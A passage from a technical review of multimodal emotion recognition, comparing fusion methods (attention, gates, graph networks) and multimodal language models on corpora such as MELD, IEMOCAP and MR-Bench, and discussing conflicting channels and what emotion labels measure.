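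Suppose the word "fine" is the query, and the recording has three stretches of sound: "I'm", a flat and falling "fine", and silence. If the scaled scores are 0, 2 and 0, the weights are 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. The word's new representation therefore comes mostly from the sound of the flat "fine". A later layer can learn that this word in this tone tends to go with sadness, a link that no average of separate classifiers could represent.

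When the words supply the queries, the network looks up the sounds relevant to each word, and using the voice for the queries reverses the lookup. *SURE* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses each channel in turn for the queries and the other two for the keys and values.

With attention, the network learns which words go with which frames, so an engineer doesn't have to pair them. The Multimodal Transformer, an influential earlier model, was built for this purpose, and Yu and colleagues describe it as working on unaligned sequences. The software still has to cut the conversation into turns correctly. In many systems for conversation, attention also works at a coarser level than the example suggests. Cai and colleagues reduce each turn to one list of features per channel before they apply attention. Attention can then link the words of one turn to the voice in another, but it can't link the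 word "fine" to the tone in which it was spoken.

A less obvious problem is that the softmax weights always add up to 1, so a query retrieves something even if the whole recording is traffic noise. Later layers may learn to discount what it retrieves. Cross-modal attention can also add a lot of complexity for a small gain. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, ordinary cross-modal attention scored 67.26% on MELD, 0.26 points above text alone.

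### Gates

A gate is a small network that sets the channel weights for each turn from that turn's features, so the weights don't have to be fixed in advance. It gives each channel a score, and a softmax converts the scores into weights. If the gate scores the words 0, the voice 1.1 and the face 0 for "I'm fine", the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the robot classifies the emotion as "sad". The same gate might give the words the most weight in a different turn.

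Marín and colleagues argue that one weight per channel is too coarse, because a channel may be good evidence for one emotion and poor evidence for another. Their gate gives each channel a separate weight for every emotion. For emotion c, the combined score is

z(c) = w_text(c) z_text(c) + w_voice(c) z_voice(c) + w_face(c) z_face(c)

where each z is a classifier's raw score, before its conversion to a probability, and the three weights for an emotion add up to 1. The effect is easiest to see with the probabilities from the example. Suppose the gate gives the words a weight of 0.6 for happy, gives the voice 0.6 for sad, splits the remaining weight equally in both cases, and weights the channels equally for neutral. Happy then scores 0.41, neutral 0.40 and sad 0.43, or 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35 after rescaling. "Sad" wins, but only just, and a robot that used the probabilities would have good reason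 to ask her how she is before assuming anything.

In practice, the per-emotion gate made little difference. Compared with the gate in the older system that Marín and colleagues were extending, it raised weighted F1 by 0.17 points on MELD, to 75.93%, and by 0.25 points on IEMOCAP, the corpus of acted conversations, to 74.11%. They again used a single random seed, so either gain could be due to chance. A gate with a single weight per channel did worse than both, at 73.47% on MELD and 73.17% on IEMOCAP. The older gate avoids this limitation by setting a separate weight for each of 1,024 features.

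The per-emotion gate raised the F1 score for fear from 10% to 15% but lowered it for disgust from 31% to 27%. Fear is so rare in MELD's test set that a few changed answers could explain the increase.

Gates need only turn-level alignment, since they can work on one summary per channel. But they learn which features went with correct answers in training, which is not the same as learning when a signal is trustworthy. Marín and colleagues point out that the older gate may give a noisy channel a large weight merely because that channel's internal numbers are large.

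### Graphs of turns and speakers

Attention and gates can treat a conversation as a sequence, while a graph network represents it as nodes joined by edges. In the simplest version, each turn is a node, and edges join it to nearby turns. The graph also records who spoke. *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets the window for these links to ten turns. Some designs, such as the older MMGCN, put the text, voice and face features in one graph, so that edges also carry information between channels.

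The network then updates all the nodes in rounds. In a basic graph convolution, one round is

H_new = A H W

where H holds the current features of every node, A holds the strengths of the edges and W is a matrix of learned weights. Multiplying by A replaces each node's features with a weighted mixture of its neighbours' features, usually including its own. After one round, "I'm fine" can contain information from the turn in which the woman mentioned the cake she had baked. After two rounds, it can also contain information from turns linked to that one.

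A graph network can learn that people tend to stay in the same mood from one of their turns to the next, and that one speaker's anger often provokes the other's. It doesn't need words and video frames to line up, but it does need correct turn boundaries and speaker labels. Labeling speakers is easier for a companion robot with one user, because it has a record of its own speech and can attribute the rest to the user, although visitors and televisions complicate this.

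Too many edges bring in irrelevant turns, and too few leave out useful context. Repeated rounds can also make all the nodes alike, which is called over-smoothing. In a conversation, this could blur a sudden change of mood, which systems already recognise less accurately than a steady mood. Some graphs also link a turn to later ones, which works for analysing a recording but not for a robot that has to reply before those turns happen.

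### How much fusion adds

Researchers measure how much the voice and face contribute with an ablation, an experiment in which they remove part of a system and see how its score changes. Wang and Beigi report the largest gains among the recent studies here. Their system's accuracy rose from 58.1% with text alone to 64.8% with all three channels on MELD, and from 66.2% to 74.3% on IEMOCAP. Li and colleagues found smaller gains of 1.7 points of weighted F1 on MELD and 3.7 on IEMOCAP. For comparison, the table gives weighted F1 for every system.

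| System | Corpus | Text alone | All three channels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Beigi | MELD, filtered | 57.9 | 64.3 | 6.4 |
| Li and colleagues | MELD | 66.1 | 67.8 | 1.7 |
| Cai and colleagues | MELD | 66.3 | 67.4 | 1.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, cross-modal attention | MELD | 67.0 | 67.3 | 0.3 |
| Yu and colleagues, full system | MELD | 67.0 | 68.8 | 1.8 |
| Wang and Beigi | IEMOCAP, filtered, four classes | 66.0 | 74.1 | 8.1 |
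| Li and colleagues | IEMOCAP, six classes | 68.7 | 72.4 | 3.7 |
| Cai and colleagues | IEMOCAP, six classes | 68.4 | 74.8 | 6.4 |

Much of the difference on MELD comes from the text models. Wang and Beigi's classified each utterance by itself and scored about eight or nine points lower than the other teams' text models. Li and colleagues gave their text model the surrounding turns, and Yu and colleagues gave theirs the whole conversation. With a weak text model, the voice and face can correct mistakes that a better text model would not have made. Wang and Beigi's fused system still scored lower than the other teams' text models, although this comparison is approximate because the test sets differ.

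The filtering probably helped as well. Wang and Beigi kept only utterances in which all three channels were present and, as far as they could check, correctly matched. Fusion should work best under those conditions, which a robot in a living room will often not have. They did not test whether their gains were statistically significant. Beigi also works for the company that supplied the face and voice recognition engines, although Wang and Beigi are fairly modest about the result and question whether the corpora require more than text.

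Adding the face channel can make results worse if the face belongs to the wrong person. MELD's scenes often show several people, so Li and colleagues trained a network to pick out the speaker by matching lip movements to the sound. When they used the first face found instead, weighted F1 on MELD fell by 2.6 points. That drop is larger than the whole gain from fusion, so it would leave the three-channel system about a point below text alone. On IEMOCAP the same change lowered the score by 1.4 points, and fusion was still worthwhile.

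Using text alone, Cai and colleagues scored nearly the same on IEMOCAP as Li and colleagues, so a better text model doesn't explain the gap between their results. Their voice-only scores differed more, at 57.7% for Cai and colleagues and 48.4% for Li and colleagues. Cai and colleagues also gained more from fusion. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues averaged over five different divisions of the corpus.

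Most systems gain more from combining channels on IEMOCAP than on MELD, perhaps because IEMOCAP's recordings and classes make the voice more useful. Its laboratory sound is probably cleaner than MELD's sitcom soundtrack. IEMOCAP also separates happy from excited and angry from frustrated. These pairs differ partly in arousal, which the voice conveys well. In a study by Cai and colleagues, adding voice to text raised weighted F1 by 4.7 points on IEMOCAP and by less than 0.2 points on MELD.

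Mai, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Divide and Refine*, offer a more general explanation from information theory. For two channels, they divide the information about the emotion into four parts:

I(Y; M₁, M₂) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

The left side is the total information that channels M₁ and M₂ give about emotion Y. U₁ and U₂ are the information that only M₁ or only M₂ supplies, R is the redundant information that either channel could supply alone, and S is synergy, the information available only when the two are combined. A cheerful voice and a smile carry mostly redundant information, while recognizing irony depends on synergy because neither the pleasant words nor the sour tone is enough to reveal it alone.

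A channel can be fairly accurate alone and still add almost nothing, because once text is available, a second channel helps only through unique information, which the text lacks, and synergy, which is information that appears only when the two are combined. Redundant information can still be useful as a backup when one channel fails, but this adds little to scores on a benchmark with clean recordings.

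A channel with little new information can also make the result worse, because the network has to learn to ignore its noise. On MELD, Mai and colleagues found that adding the face to text and voice lowered weighted F1 from 58.92% to 58.78% in the MMGCN model and from 58.54% to 58.11% in MM-DFN. In a third model, it raised the score from 62.83% to 64.28%, so the face does contain some useful evidence, but not every architecture can extract it.

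Marín and colleagues report much higher scores on MELD, at about 76%, but these don't show that fusion adds more, because they did not report a text-only version. Their voice encoder had also already been trained on emotional speech from unspecified corpora, and they could not rule out that these included MELD or IEMOCAP.

### Do the gains exceed chance?

The same network design can score differently each time it is trained, because training involves random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Li and colleagues trained their fused system five times, and its weighted F1 varied by about 0.07 points on MELD and 0.12 on IEMOCAP. The gains over text alone, 1.7 and 3.7 points, are far larger. The team didn't report the variation for text alone, but it would have to be very large to account for the IEMOCAP gain.

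Other systems appear to be much less stable. Meng and colleagues report ten runs each for nine earlier models, with standard deviations on MELD from 0.54 to 1.58 points of F1, compared with 0.25 for their own model. The paper warrants some caution because its reference list includes an article on the Model for End-stage Liver Disease, also abbreviated MELD, apparently in place of the one on the corpus. If a model's standard deviation is 1 point, two single runs of the same design will differ by more than a point about half the time. A researcher who trained a text model once and a fused model once could easily report a gain of that size by luck.

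Cai and colleagues averaged ten runs, which reduces noise, and their gain on MELD was 1.07 points. Even if each version had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.45, so the gain is probably real. The effect of adding each channel alone is less certain. Adding only the voice to the text raised the score by 0.15 points, and adding only the face lowered it by 0.14. The voice and face may help only in combination, or these small changes may be noise. Cai and colleagues gave no standard deviations, so there is no way to tell which.

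Smaller corpora produce noisier results. *Reliability-aware Cross-sample Enhancement for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports five runs of one system on two collections of online video labelled as positive or negative. The 95% confidence interval for F1 was ±0.97 points on CMU-MOSI and ±0.31 on the much larger CMU-MOSEI.

Repeated training also doesn't measure how accuracy varies between speakers, which matters more to a robot's user than variation between runs, because every run uses the same test recordings. One percentage point of accuracy on MELD is 26 utterances, all from a single sitcom, and the usual IEMOCAP test session has two actors. A gain that is stable across runs can still disappear with a different speaker. Li and colleagues' five divisions of IEMOCAP reduce this problem, but the corpus has only ten speakers.

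### When the channels disagree

When the words, voice and face all indicate happiness, one channel is enough. Combining them should matter more when they conflict, so average gains may understate its value in those cases. A bad combination also does the most damage when the channels conflict.

Yu and colleagues tested this on CH-SIMS, a collection of Chinese video clips whose annotators labelled the words, voice and face separately as well as together. They called a conflict severe if the label for any one channel was positive when the overall label was negative, or the reverse. Of the 457 test clips, 149 met this definition. They called the other 308 "benign conflicts", although that group would include any clip whose channels agreed completely.

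Three earlier fusion systems averaged about 60% accuracy on the benign group and 42% on the severe group. These figures must be for finer distinctions than positive versus negative, because Yu and colleagues' own system makes that simpler distinction correctly for 81% of the same clips. Part of the drop may be due to clips that are hard for any method, and for people too, but it still suggests that ordinary fusion handles contradictions poorly.

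One solution is to let the system use a single channel instead of combining all three. The system first makes four predictions: one from all the channels together, and one each from the words, voice and face. A second network, called an agent, then selects one of the four. The agent learns by trial and error. If the selected prediction is right, the agent receives a reward equal to the probability that the prediction gave its answer. If it is wrong, the agent receives a penalty of that size. A wrong answer given a probability of 0.9 therefore brings a larger penalty than one given 0.4, which discourages the agent from choosing a channel that gives a high probability to a wrong answer.

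The agent selected the fused prediction 62% of the time for the benign group and 49% for severe conflicts. In severe conflicts, it selected the prediction from words 25% of the time and the one from voice 20%. The full system was 72.4% accurate on the benign group and 50.3% on severe conflicts, where the best earlier system reached 44.1%. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a speaker sarcastically says "Zhang Yang, thank you", and the system disregarded the polite words and correctly gave a negative score. Letting the agent choose pairs of channels, such as voice and face without words, gave slightly worse results.

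The gain was larger on the benign group than on the severe one, so the agent can't fully explain it. Yu and colleagues also changed how they trained the text model, using the voice and face classifiers as teachers to pass on some of their information. Li and colleagues instead trained the voice and face models to imitate the text model, because text was the most accurate channel. Both teams report that their method helped. But a voice model trained to match the text model may be less useful for a turn like "I'm fine", when the voice can reveal an emotion that the words don't.

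A system can also score well overall but fail on rare emotions. Yu and colleagues' full system had the highest weighted F1 in their comparison on MELD, but it recognised only 14% of the frightened utterances.

A gentler approach is to keep every channel and reduce the weight of unreliable ones. Li and colleagues calculate a quality score for each channel from how well its features separate the emotions, how spread out its predictions are, and a learned estimate. They keep the score between 0.1 and 1, so even a very poor channel retains some influence. Cai and colleagues estimate uncertainty more directly. They represent each channel's features by a mean μ and a spread σ, and draw the value that the network uses from that range:

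z = μ + εσ

where ε is random noise. A large σ indicates an uncertain signal. Several small networks, called experts, process the features, and a gate favours the experts with the lowest uncertainty. Removing this component lowered weighted F1 by 0.57 points on IEMOCAP and 0.34 on MELD.

Uncertainty estimates help more with a blurred face or a noisy recording than with a polite lie. When the woman in the example says "I'm fine", the video, audio and transcript may all be of excellent quality. The three classifiers are also about equally confident, so weighting them by confidence would give them nearly equal weights, and the answer would be "neutral".

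Learned weights can fail even when the problem is ordinary noise. Marín and colleagues tested their per-emotion gate on IEMOCAP after degrading only the sound, with loud background noise in one test and half of the audio data missing in another. Average weighted F1 fell from 74.11% to 20.61%. Ignoring the voice would have worked far better, since other systems score about 68% on IEMOCAP from the words alone. The gate had learned its weights from clean recordings, in which the voice was reliable. Training on degraded recordings recovered about half of the loss.

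Differences in score between methods of handling conflict between channels can be due to chance. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) compares several formulas for representing this conflict in a system designed to recognise mixed feelings. The formulas scored between 0.676 and 0.717 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class equally. But when the researchers retrained one fusion model with three different random seeds, its score ranged from 0.677 to 0.727, and they concluded that their comparison of formulas had measured noise.

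All these methods also depend on their training labels. A gate or an agent will learn to give more weight to a flat voice than to the words "I'm fine" only if people labelled the speakers in similar recordings as sad.

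## Do large models that see, hear and read do better?

The fusion systems described so far choose from a fixed list of emotions or give numbers on fixed scales. A multimodal language model, which accepts images, video or sound as well as text, can also describe a feeling in free text and give reasons for its answer. Its training on text also gives it general knowledge, such as that a cancelled visit is usually disappointing. So far, these abilities have not made such models clearly more accurate than small specialist systems. When the words contradict the face and voice, many of these models usually give an answer that matches the words, which is a weakness in cases like that of the woman who says "I'm fine".

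### From video and sound to tokens

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, so video and sound must be converted to the same form. Encoders like those in the fusion systems first turn the frames and the waveform into features. A smaller network, called an adapter or projection, then converts the features into lists as long as those for text. The software places all the lists in one sequence with the transcript and an instruction, such as "Which emotion does the speaker express?" From this sequence, the language model, or decoder, writes an answer one token at a time.

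Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, a survey, write the choice of each token as

rᵢ = argmax π(r | Q, X, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Q is the instruction, X is the recording with any transcript, and r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already written. The function π gives the probability of each possible next token r, and argmax picks the most probable one. The same model can therefore answer with a single label, a valence score or a paragraph, depending on the instruction.

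This design needs no separate fusion step. The decoder's attention layers relate every token to the ones before it, so a token for a frown can influence how the model interprets a later word. But the model receives only the video frames that the software samples, so it misses an expression that comes and goes between two frames. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave one model two frames per second with the sound interleaved. They gave three others, which can't process sound, 16 frames per clip, regardless of length.

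### Adapting a general model to emotion

Without adaptation, these models often do worse on emotion than on other multimodal tasks, according to *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier survey from the same group. The remedy that takes the fewest resources is prompting, which changes the input but not the model. Wu and colleagues describe SpeechCueLLM, which puts measurements of the voice into words and adds them to the prompt so that a text model can use them. They also describe SoV, which draws numbered boxes and facial landmarks on the image to direct the model to the right person and the relevant parts of the face. Developers can also include a few labelled examples in the prompt.

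In supervised tuning, developers pair recordings with the answers they want and adjust some of the model's weights so that it reproduces those answers. Answers are expensive to write by hand, so developers often have other models draft them. For a collection called MERR, software described the facial action units, the scene and the voice, and a language model combined these notes with the subtitles. This produced 28,618 clips with rough descriptions. Experts helped select a smaller set of 4,487 clips with more detailed descriptions. The model also learns any errors in the drafts that the experts miss.

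Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, so it can use clips that have emotion labels but no written explanations. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. R1-Omni, a small audiovisual model, was first tuned on 580 clips with written explanations, then trained with reinforcement learning on 15,306 clips that had only emotion labels. However, rewarding the right label doesn't ensure a sensible explanation. Facial-R1 therefore also rewards correct action units, and AffectGPT-R1 rewards agreement between the written reasons and the final emotion.

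### Scenes, descriptions and reasons

Unlike a classifier that receives only a cropped face, a multimodal language model can use the whole picture, so a table set for two and an uncut cake could count as evidence that the woman in it was expecting someone. The model could also describe her as "resigned" or "putting on a brave face", neither of which is on Ekman's list of basic emotions. Such a description may be more useful than "neutral" when a robot's dialogue model chooses a reply.

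Free descriptions are harder to score than labels. If the annotators wrote "joyful" and the model wrote "surprised", the answer is wrong, but closer than "angry" would be. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) handles this by looking up each emotion word's valence, arousal and dominance in a published list. It calculates the distance d between two words on these scales and gives the pair a similarity based on exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It then compares each word in the model's answer with its closest match in the annotators' answer, and vice versa. The score also drops if one list is much longer than the other, so a model can't gain by naming every emotion.

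A model's reasons could help a carer decide whether to act on an alert. "She said she was fine, but paused before answering and looked away" is easier to check than "sad, 0.6". But a model can give a convincing reason that has no basis in the recording, such as a trembling voice in a video without sound. Wu and colleagues describe EmotionHallucer, a 2,742-question test for such inventions, and a training method that hides one channel and discourages the model from citing evidence that only that channel could supply. Even when a model accurately describes a frown, the frown may not have determined its answer.

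### General models against specialists

Wu and colleagues report that, with suitable prompting or tuning, methods built on language models have become competitive with specialised emotion systems. Results from individual tests are mixed, and the untuned commercial models in them don't consistently lead.

On MELD, the *Friends* corpus, an untuned commercial model did worse than a small trained system. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 on single utterances, without the surrounding conversation. With a minimal prompt, it was 59.7% accurate from the transcript and 58.0% when it also received the sound. Wang and Beigi's small fusion system, which also classified each utterance by itself, reached 64.8% with all three channels. The two teams used different selections of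 utterances. The fusion system also had the face, and it had trained on *Friends*, so it could learn how those annotators used their labels. Still, adding channels improved the small system's accuracy but not the large model's.

Jing and Laban found a similar ranking on eNTERFACE'05, a corpus in which people perform short scripted sentences. gpt-audio-1.5 reached 90.7% at best, while a small neural network reached 96% from only six numbers per utterance: valence, arousal and dominance scores for the words and the same three for the voice. The network's result is less impressive than it sounds because the corpus uses a closed set of sentences, each written for a particular emotion, and a trained classifier can learn these pairings.

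Wang and colleagues compared the designs more directly by using a language model with 0.6 billion parameters as the fusion network. They tuned it on the same features as nine conventional fusion systems, and all ten classified clips as positive or negative with different channels missing. On CMU-MOSI, a collection of online opinion videos, the language model averaged 67.7%, within the conventional systems' range of 65.2% to 68.6%. On IEMOCAP, the corpus of acted conversations, it averaged 82.3%, compared with 80.9% for the best conventional system. These results suggest that a small language model can work as a fusion network but isn't dramatically better than conventional ones.

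Gao and colleagues tested larger and newer models on 2,524 videos. In one task, models answered yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about one video or a pair. In another, they named the emotions in their own words. The table shows scores only for the videos in which people express emotions. The other videos test whether models can predict what a viewer would feel.

| Model | Kind | Answering questions | Naming emotions |
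|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | General, open | 62.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | General, proprietary | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | General, open, with sound | 61.4% | 49.9% |
| Emotion-Qwen | Tuned for emotion | 59.1% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General, proprietary | 57.8% | 47.9% |
| R1-Omni-0.5B | Tuned for emotion, with sound | 55.3% | 27.7% |
| AffectGPT | Tuned for emotion | 40.0% | 33.2% |
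| Random guessing | | 40.1% | |

The best general models beat the emotion-tuned ones here, but this is weak evidence against the claim that tuning helps, because the table doesn't compare the same model before and after tuning, and the tuned models are built on older or smaller models. AffectGPT scored about as well as guessing would, so it may have struggled with the question format as well as the emotions. All the models did poorly on paired videos, where the best score was 54.9%.

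GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received no sound, so their scores don't measure how well they interpret a voice. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage, because Gao and colleagues used it to combine other models' notes into draft emotion labels, which people then checked. Both models are older than the leading models of late 2026, which could well score higher.

### MR-Bench: clips with misleading words

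Wang and colleagues built MR-Bench to test what these models do when the channels disagree. For each of the 900 short clips in its main part, a model only has to classify the speaker's overall sentiment as positive or negative. In 620 clips, the words suggest the wrong answer, as in sarcasm, a polite refusal or a child smiling while announcing bad news. In the other 280, the words suggest the correct answer, but a facial expression or gesture is misleading.

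Wang and colleagues picked candidate clips whose label disagreed with separate judgments of the words, face or voice. Four text-only language models then read each transcript. A clip entered the misleading-words group only if at least three models gave the wrong answer, and the other group only if at least three were right. Three people then judged the transcript, the muted video and the full clip, in that order. The researchers kept a clip if the majority recovered the label from the full clip but was misled when given only the misleading channel. Of 2,040 candidates, 1,337 remained after the language-model step and 900 after the human one.

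The untuned multimodal models were all open models from 2024 and 2025 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored well below the 50% expected from guessing on the clips with misleading words. The best, Qwen2-Audio-7B, was right on 32.7% of these clips using sound alone. MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which received both video and sound, were right on 30.2% and 28.7%. All three scored about 90% or more on the clips whose words carry the answer.

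Wang and colleagues tested three models that accept video but not sound, giving each the same clips with and without the transcript. This allows a closer comparison.

| Model | Misleading words: muted video | Misleading words: video and transcript | Correct words: muted video | Correct words: video and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 67.7% | 21.6% | 60.7% | 98.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 68.9% | 15.8% | 40.7% | 98.2% |
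| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.1% | 13.2% | 42.5% | 99.3% |

Adding the transcript lowered accuracy on the misleading-words clips by 46.1 to 53.1 points. The models had often got the right answer from the face and body, then gave a different one once they had the words. A companion robot that could detect the woman's sadness from silent video might therefore classify her as cheerful after reading "I'm fine".

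The table also shows why a model would learn to rely on words. When the words were correct, the transcript raised accuracy by 38 to 58 points. If the words in every clip were either correct or misleading, InternVL3 would do better with the transcript unless the words misled in more than about 45% of clips, and the other two models unless they misled in a little over 50%. Misleading words are much rarer than that in ordinary test sets. Wang and colleagues also classified complete test sets, counting a clip as a conflict when the words clearly suggested the wrong label and the face or voice clearly suggested the right one. Conflicts made up 7% of clips in the Chinese collection CH-SIMSv2, 4% in IEMOCAP's test session and 0.4% in CMU-MOSEI. The last two figures may be too low, because small models judged the words, face and voice separately in those sets.

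### What reversing the answers reveals

As a control, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, to answer from the transcripts, then swapped its positive and negative answers. This "text inversion" was right on 94.4% of the misleading-words clips, far above every multimodal model, but on only 0.7% of the other group.

A system could therefore score high on the misleading-words clips without using the face or voice, by contradicting the words every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that results for the two groups have to be interpreted together, along with tests of the same model with and without text.

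The clips in the first group were selected because text models misread them, and Qwen2.5-7B was on the selection panel. Any model that relies heavily on words will score below chance on them, even if it does well in ordinary conversation. The clips may be especially hard for the tested Qwen models, since two of the four panel models were also from the Qwen family. The 32.7% therefore measures how models handle a particular kind of difficult clip and doesn't predict a robot's error rate at home.

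Another weakness of the comparison between groups is that their clips come from different sources. About three-quarters of the misleading-words clips come from IEMOCAP and MELD, but none of the other 280 clips do, and most of those come from online opinion videos. Differences in acting, picture quality and subject could therefore explain part of the gap between the groups. They can't explain the drop of 46 to 53 points, because it was measured using the same model on the same clips.

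### Training a model to keep the channels apart

To find where the words override the other channels, Wang and colleagues examined their own 0.6-billion-parameter fusion model. On four standard test sets, it was right on 90% to 98% of clips whose channels agreed and 17% to 59% of clips whose channels conflicted. Without the text, it was right on 63% to 87% of the conflicting clips.

They then compared the model's internal numbers for the full input with those for each channel alone:

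ρⱼ = cos(h_full − h_none, hⱼ − h_none)

Here h_full is the average internal state with all channels present, hⱼ is the state with only channel j, and h_none is the state with no content. Subtracting h_none removes the instruction's effect. A ρ near 1 means channel j alone moves the state in nearly the same direction as the full input. For the words, ρ averaged 0.49 to 0.63 over the first two-thirds of the layers and rose to between 0.68 and 0.81 in the last third, while the value for the face fell. So the full-input state becomes more like the text-only state just before the model answers. Wang and colleagues note that this similarity doesn't prove the words caused the answer.

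The proposed remedy, CoVeR, changes only the training. For each clip, the model makes one prediction from all the channels together and another from each channel alone. Training pushes each single-channel prediction towards a label for that channel, so the words of a sarcastic remark can be labelled positive and the face negative. If the face or voice prediction clearly disagrees with the one from the words, training doesn't use the clip's overall label to correct the combined prediction. This is meant to avoid pulling the same weights towards opposite answers.

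| System | Misleading words | Correct words |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion model, ordinary training | 58.8% | 93.1% |
| Fusion model, CoVeR | 61.7% | 93.6% |
| CoVeR, face and voice can override | 63.0% | 84.8% |
| Always answering "negative" | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Text inversion | 94.4% | 0.7% |

CoVeR's gain of 2.9 points on the misleading-words clips is about the same as the standard deviation across its three training runs, which was 2.8 points. Always answering "negative" does slightly better on these clips, because most of them are negative. The fusion models had trained on other clips from the same collections and could have learned which answer was more common, so their scores of around 60% don't show that they are twice as good as the untuned models.

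A more direct measure is how often adding the words turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Of the misleading-words clips that the ordinary fusion model got right from face and voice alone, it got 32.2% wrong once the words were added. With CoVeR, the figure was 30.1%. The improvement is small, and CoVeR takes 5.7 times as long for each pass through the training data and needs separate labels for every channel. Letting the face and voice override the combined answer helps a little more with misleading words, but it loses almost nine points when the words are right.

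Making the model larger didn't solve the problem within the range tested. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni was right on 160 of the 620 clips with misleading words, and the 7-billion-parameter version was right on 178. Fusion models built on language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters showed no consistent trend with size. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show whether much larger ones have the same weakness.

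### Ordinary disagreement between speech and text

Jing and Laban measured how far words and voice disagree in existing recordings, without selecting only the extreme cases. They estimated the valence, arousal and dominance of each transcript by averaging published ratings of its words. They then scored the voice on the same three scales with a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on rated podcasts. Their measure of disagreement is the distance d between the two sets of scores.

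They then fitted two overlapping bell curves, N₁ and N₂, to the distances in the training recordings. N₂ has the larger mean and represents disagreement. The probability that an utterance belongs to it is

p = w₂N₂(d) / (w₁N₁(d) + w₂N₂(d))

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of utterances that each curve accounts for. This score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with people's judgments of disagreement, so it is useful but far from exact. Averaging word ratings handles negation badly. The voice scores also depend partly on the spoken words, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found for a similar model, and this could hide some real conflicts.

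Disagreement between words and voice had a modest effect on gpt-audio-1.5. On MELD, with sound and a minimal prompt, the model was 59.7% accurate when the two agreed and 54.9% when they disagreed. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for the emotion, utterance length and other differences. A ratio of 1.20 means the odds of an error rise by 20% for each standard deviation increase in disagreement.

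| Corpus | Transcript only | Transcript and sound |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05, scripted sentences | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| MELD, sitcom dialogue | 1.11 (not significant) | 1.15 |
| CMU-MOSEI, online opinion videos | 1.22 | 1.20 |

Jing and Laban attribute the errors to combining two channels that disagree. If so, disagreement should do more harm when the model receives the audio than when it has only the transcript. That was clearly true only for the scripted sentences. On MELD, the difference between the two conditions was not significant, and on CMU-MOSEI the odds ratios were almost the same. Utterances whose words and voice disagree may simply be harder to classify, even from the transcript.

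Results from the other models add little support. On samples from MELD and CMU-MOSEI, neither Qwen2.5-Omni nor GLM-4-Voice showed a significant effect, although the samples were smaller. GLM-4-Voice was also a weak classifier. On eNTERFACE'05, adding sound changed more than a third of its answers without making it more accurate.

Telling a model how to handle conflicting cues does not reliably improve its accuracy. Jing and Laban wrote a longer prompt with cues for each emotion and an instruction for resolving disagreement. When gpt-audio-1.5 was given sound, the prompt raised its accuracy from 87.3% to 90.7% on the scripted sentences but lowered it from 58.0% to 54.0% on MELD. They also cite an experiment by Billa in which audio language models usually followed the text when the voice contradicted it, even when instructed to trust the voice. In research by Ben-David and colleagues, which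 they also cite, human listeners tended instead to give tone of voice more weight than the meaning of the words.

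## Do the labels record what people feel?

Human listeners also have to weigh a pleasant sentence against an unhappy tone, and researchers usually treat their judgments as the correct answers when scoring a system. Those judgments may differ from what the speaker felt. When the woman whose daughter cancelled a visit says "I'm fine", she might report afterwards that she was sad, while strangers who watch the recording agree that she looks calm. If she were an actor, her director might have asked her to sound resigned. A system that answers "neutral" would match the strangers' label but not her own report or the director's instruction.

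### Felt, perceived and acted emotion

Felt emotion is what the person experiences. Researchers usually measure it by self-report, asking people how they felt after watching a film or doing a task. Perceived emotion is what observers infer from a recording, and acted emotion is what an actor was trying to show.

IEMOCAP and MELD, the two standard conversation corpora, contain acting, but observers voted on the emotion in each turn, so the labels record perceived emotion. CREMA-D has over 7,000 recordings of 91 actors, and RAVDESS has 24 professional actors speaking and singing. Labels in these two usually name the emotion the actor set out to express. Wang and Beigi trained part of their voice model on such recordings, then tested the whole system on MELD and IEMOCAP, where the labels record perceived emotion instead. Self-reports are rarer, but DynEmo and BRAVE, both made by filming people's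 reactions, include them.

| Label | Who decides | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt | The person in the recording | DynEmo, BRAVE | People may not notice, name or admit a feeling |
| Perceived | Observers | IEMOCAP, MELD | Observers may all miss a hidden feeling |
| Acted | Whoever instructs the actor | CREMA-D, RAVDESS | The actor may not feel the emotion, or may perform it badly |

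No bodily measurement can settle which label is right. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on faces, reports that when people are angry their skin conductance (a measure of sweating) can rise, fall or stay the same, and that it also rises in other emotions. Every available standard therefore depends on somebody's judgment. Barrett and colleagues argue that what researchers call accuracy is agreement between a system and a person, or between two people.

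### Do faces reveal feelings?

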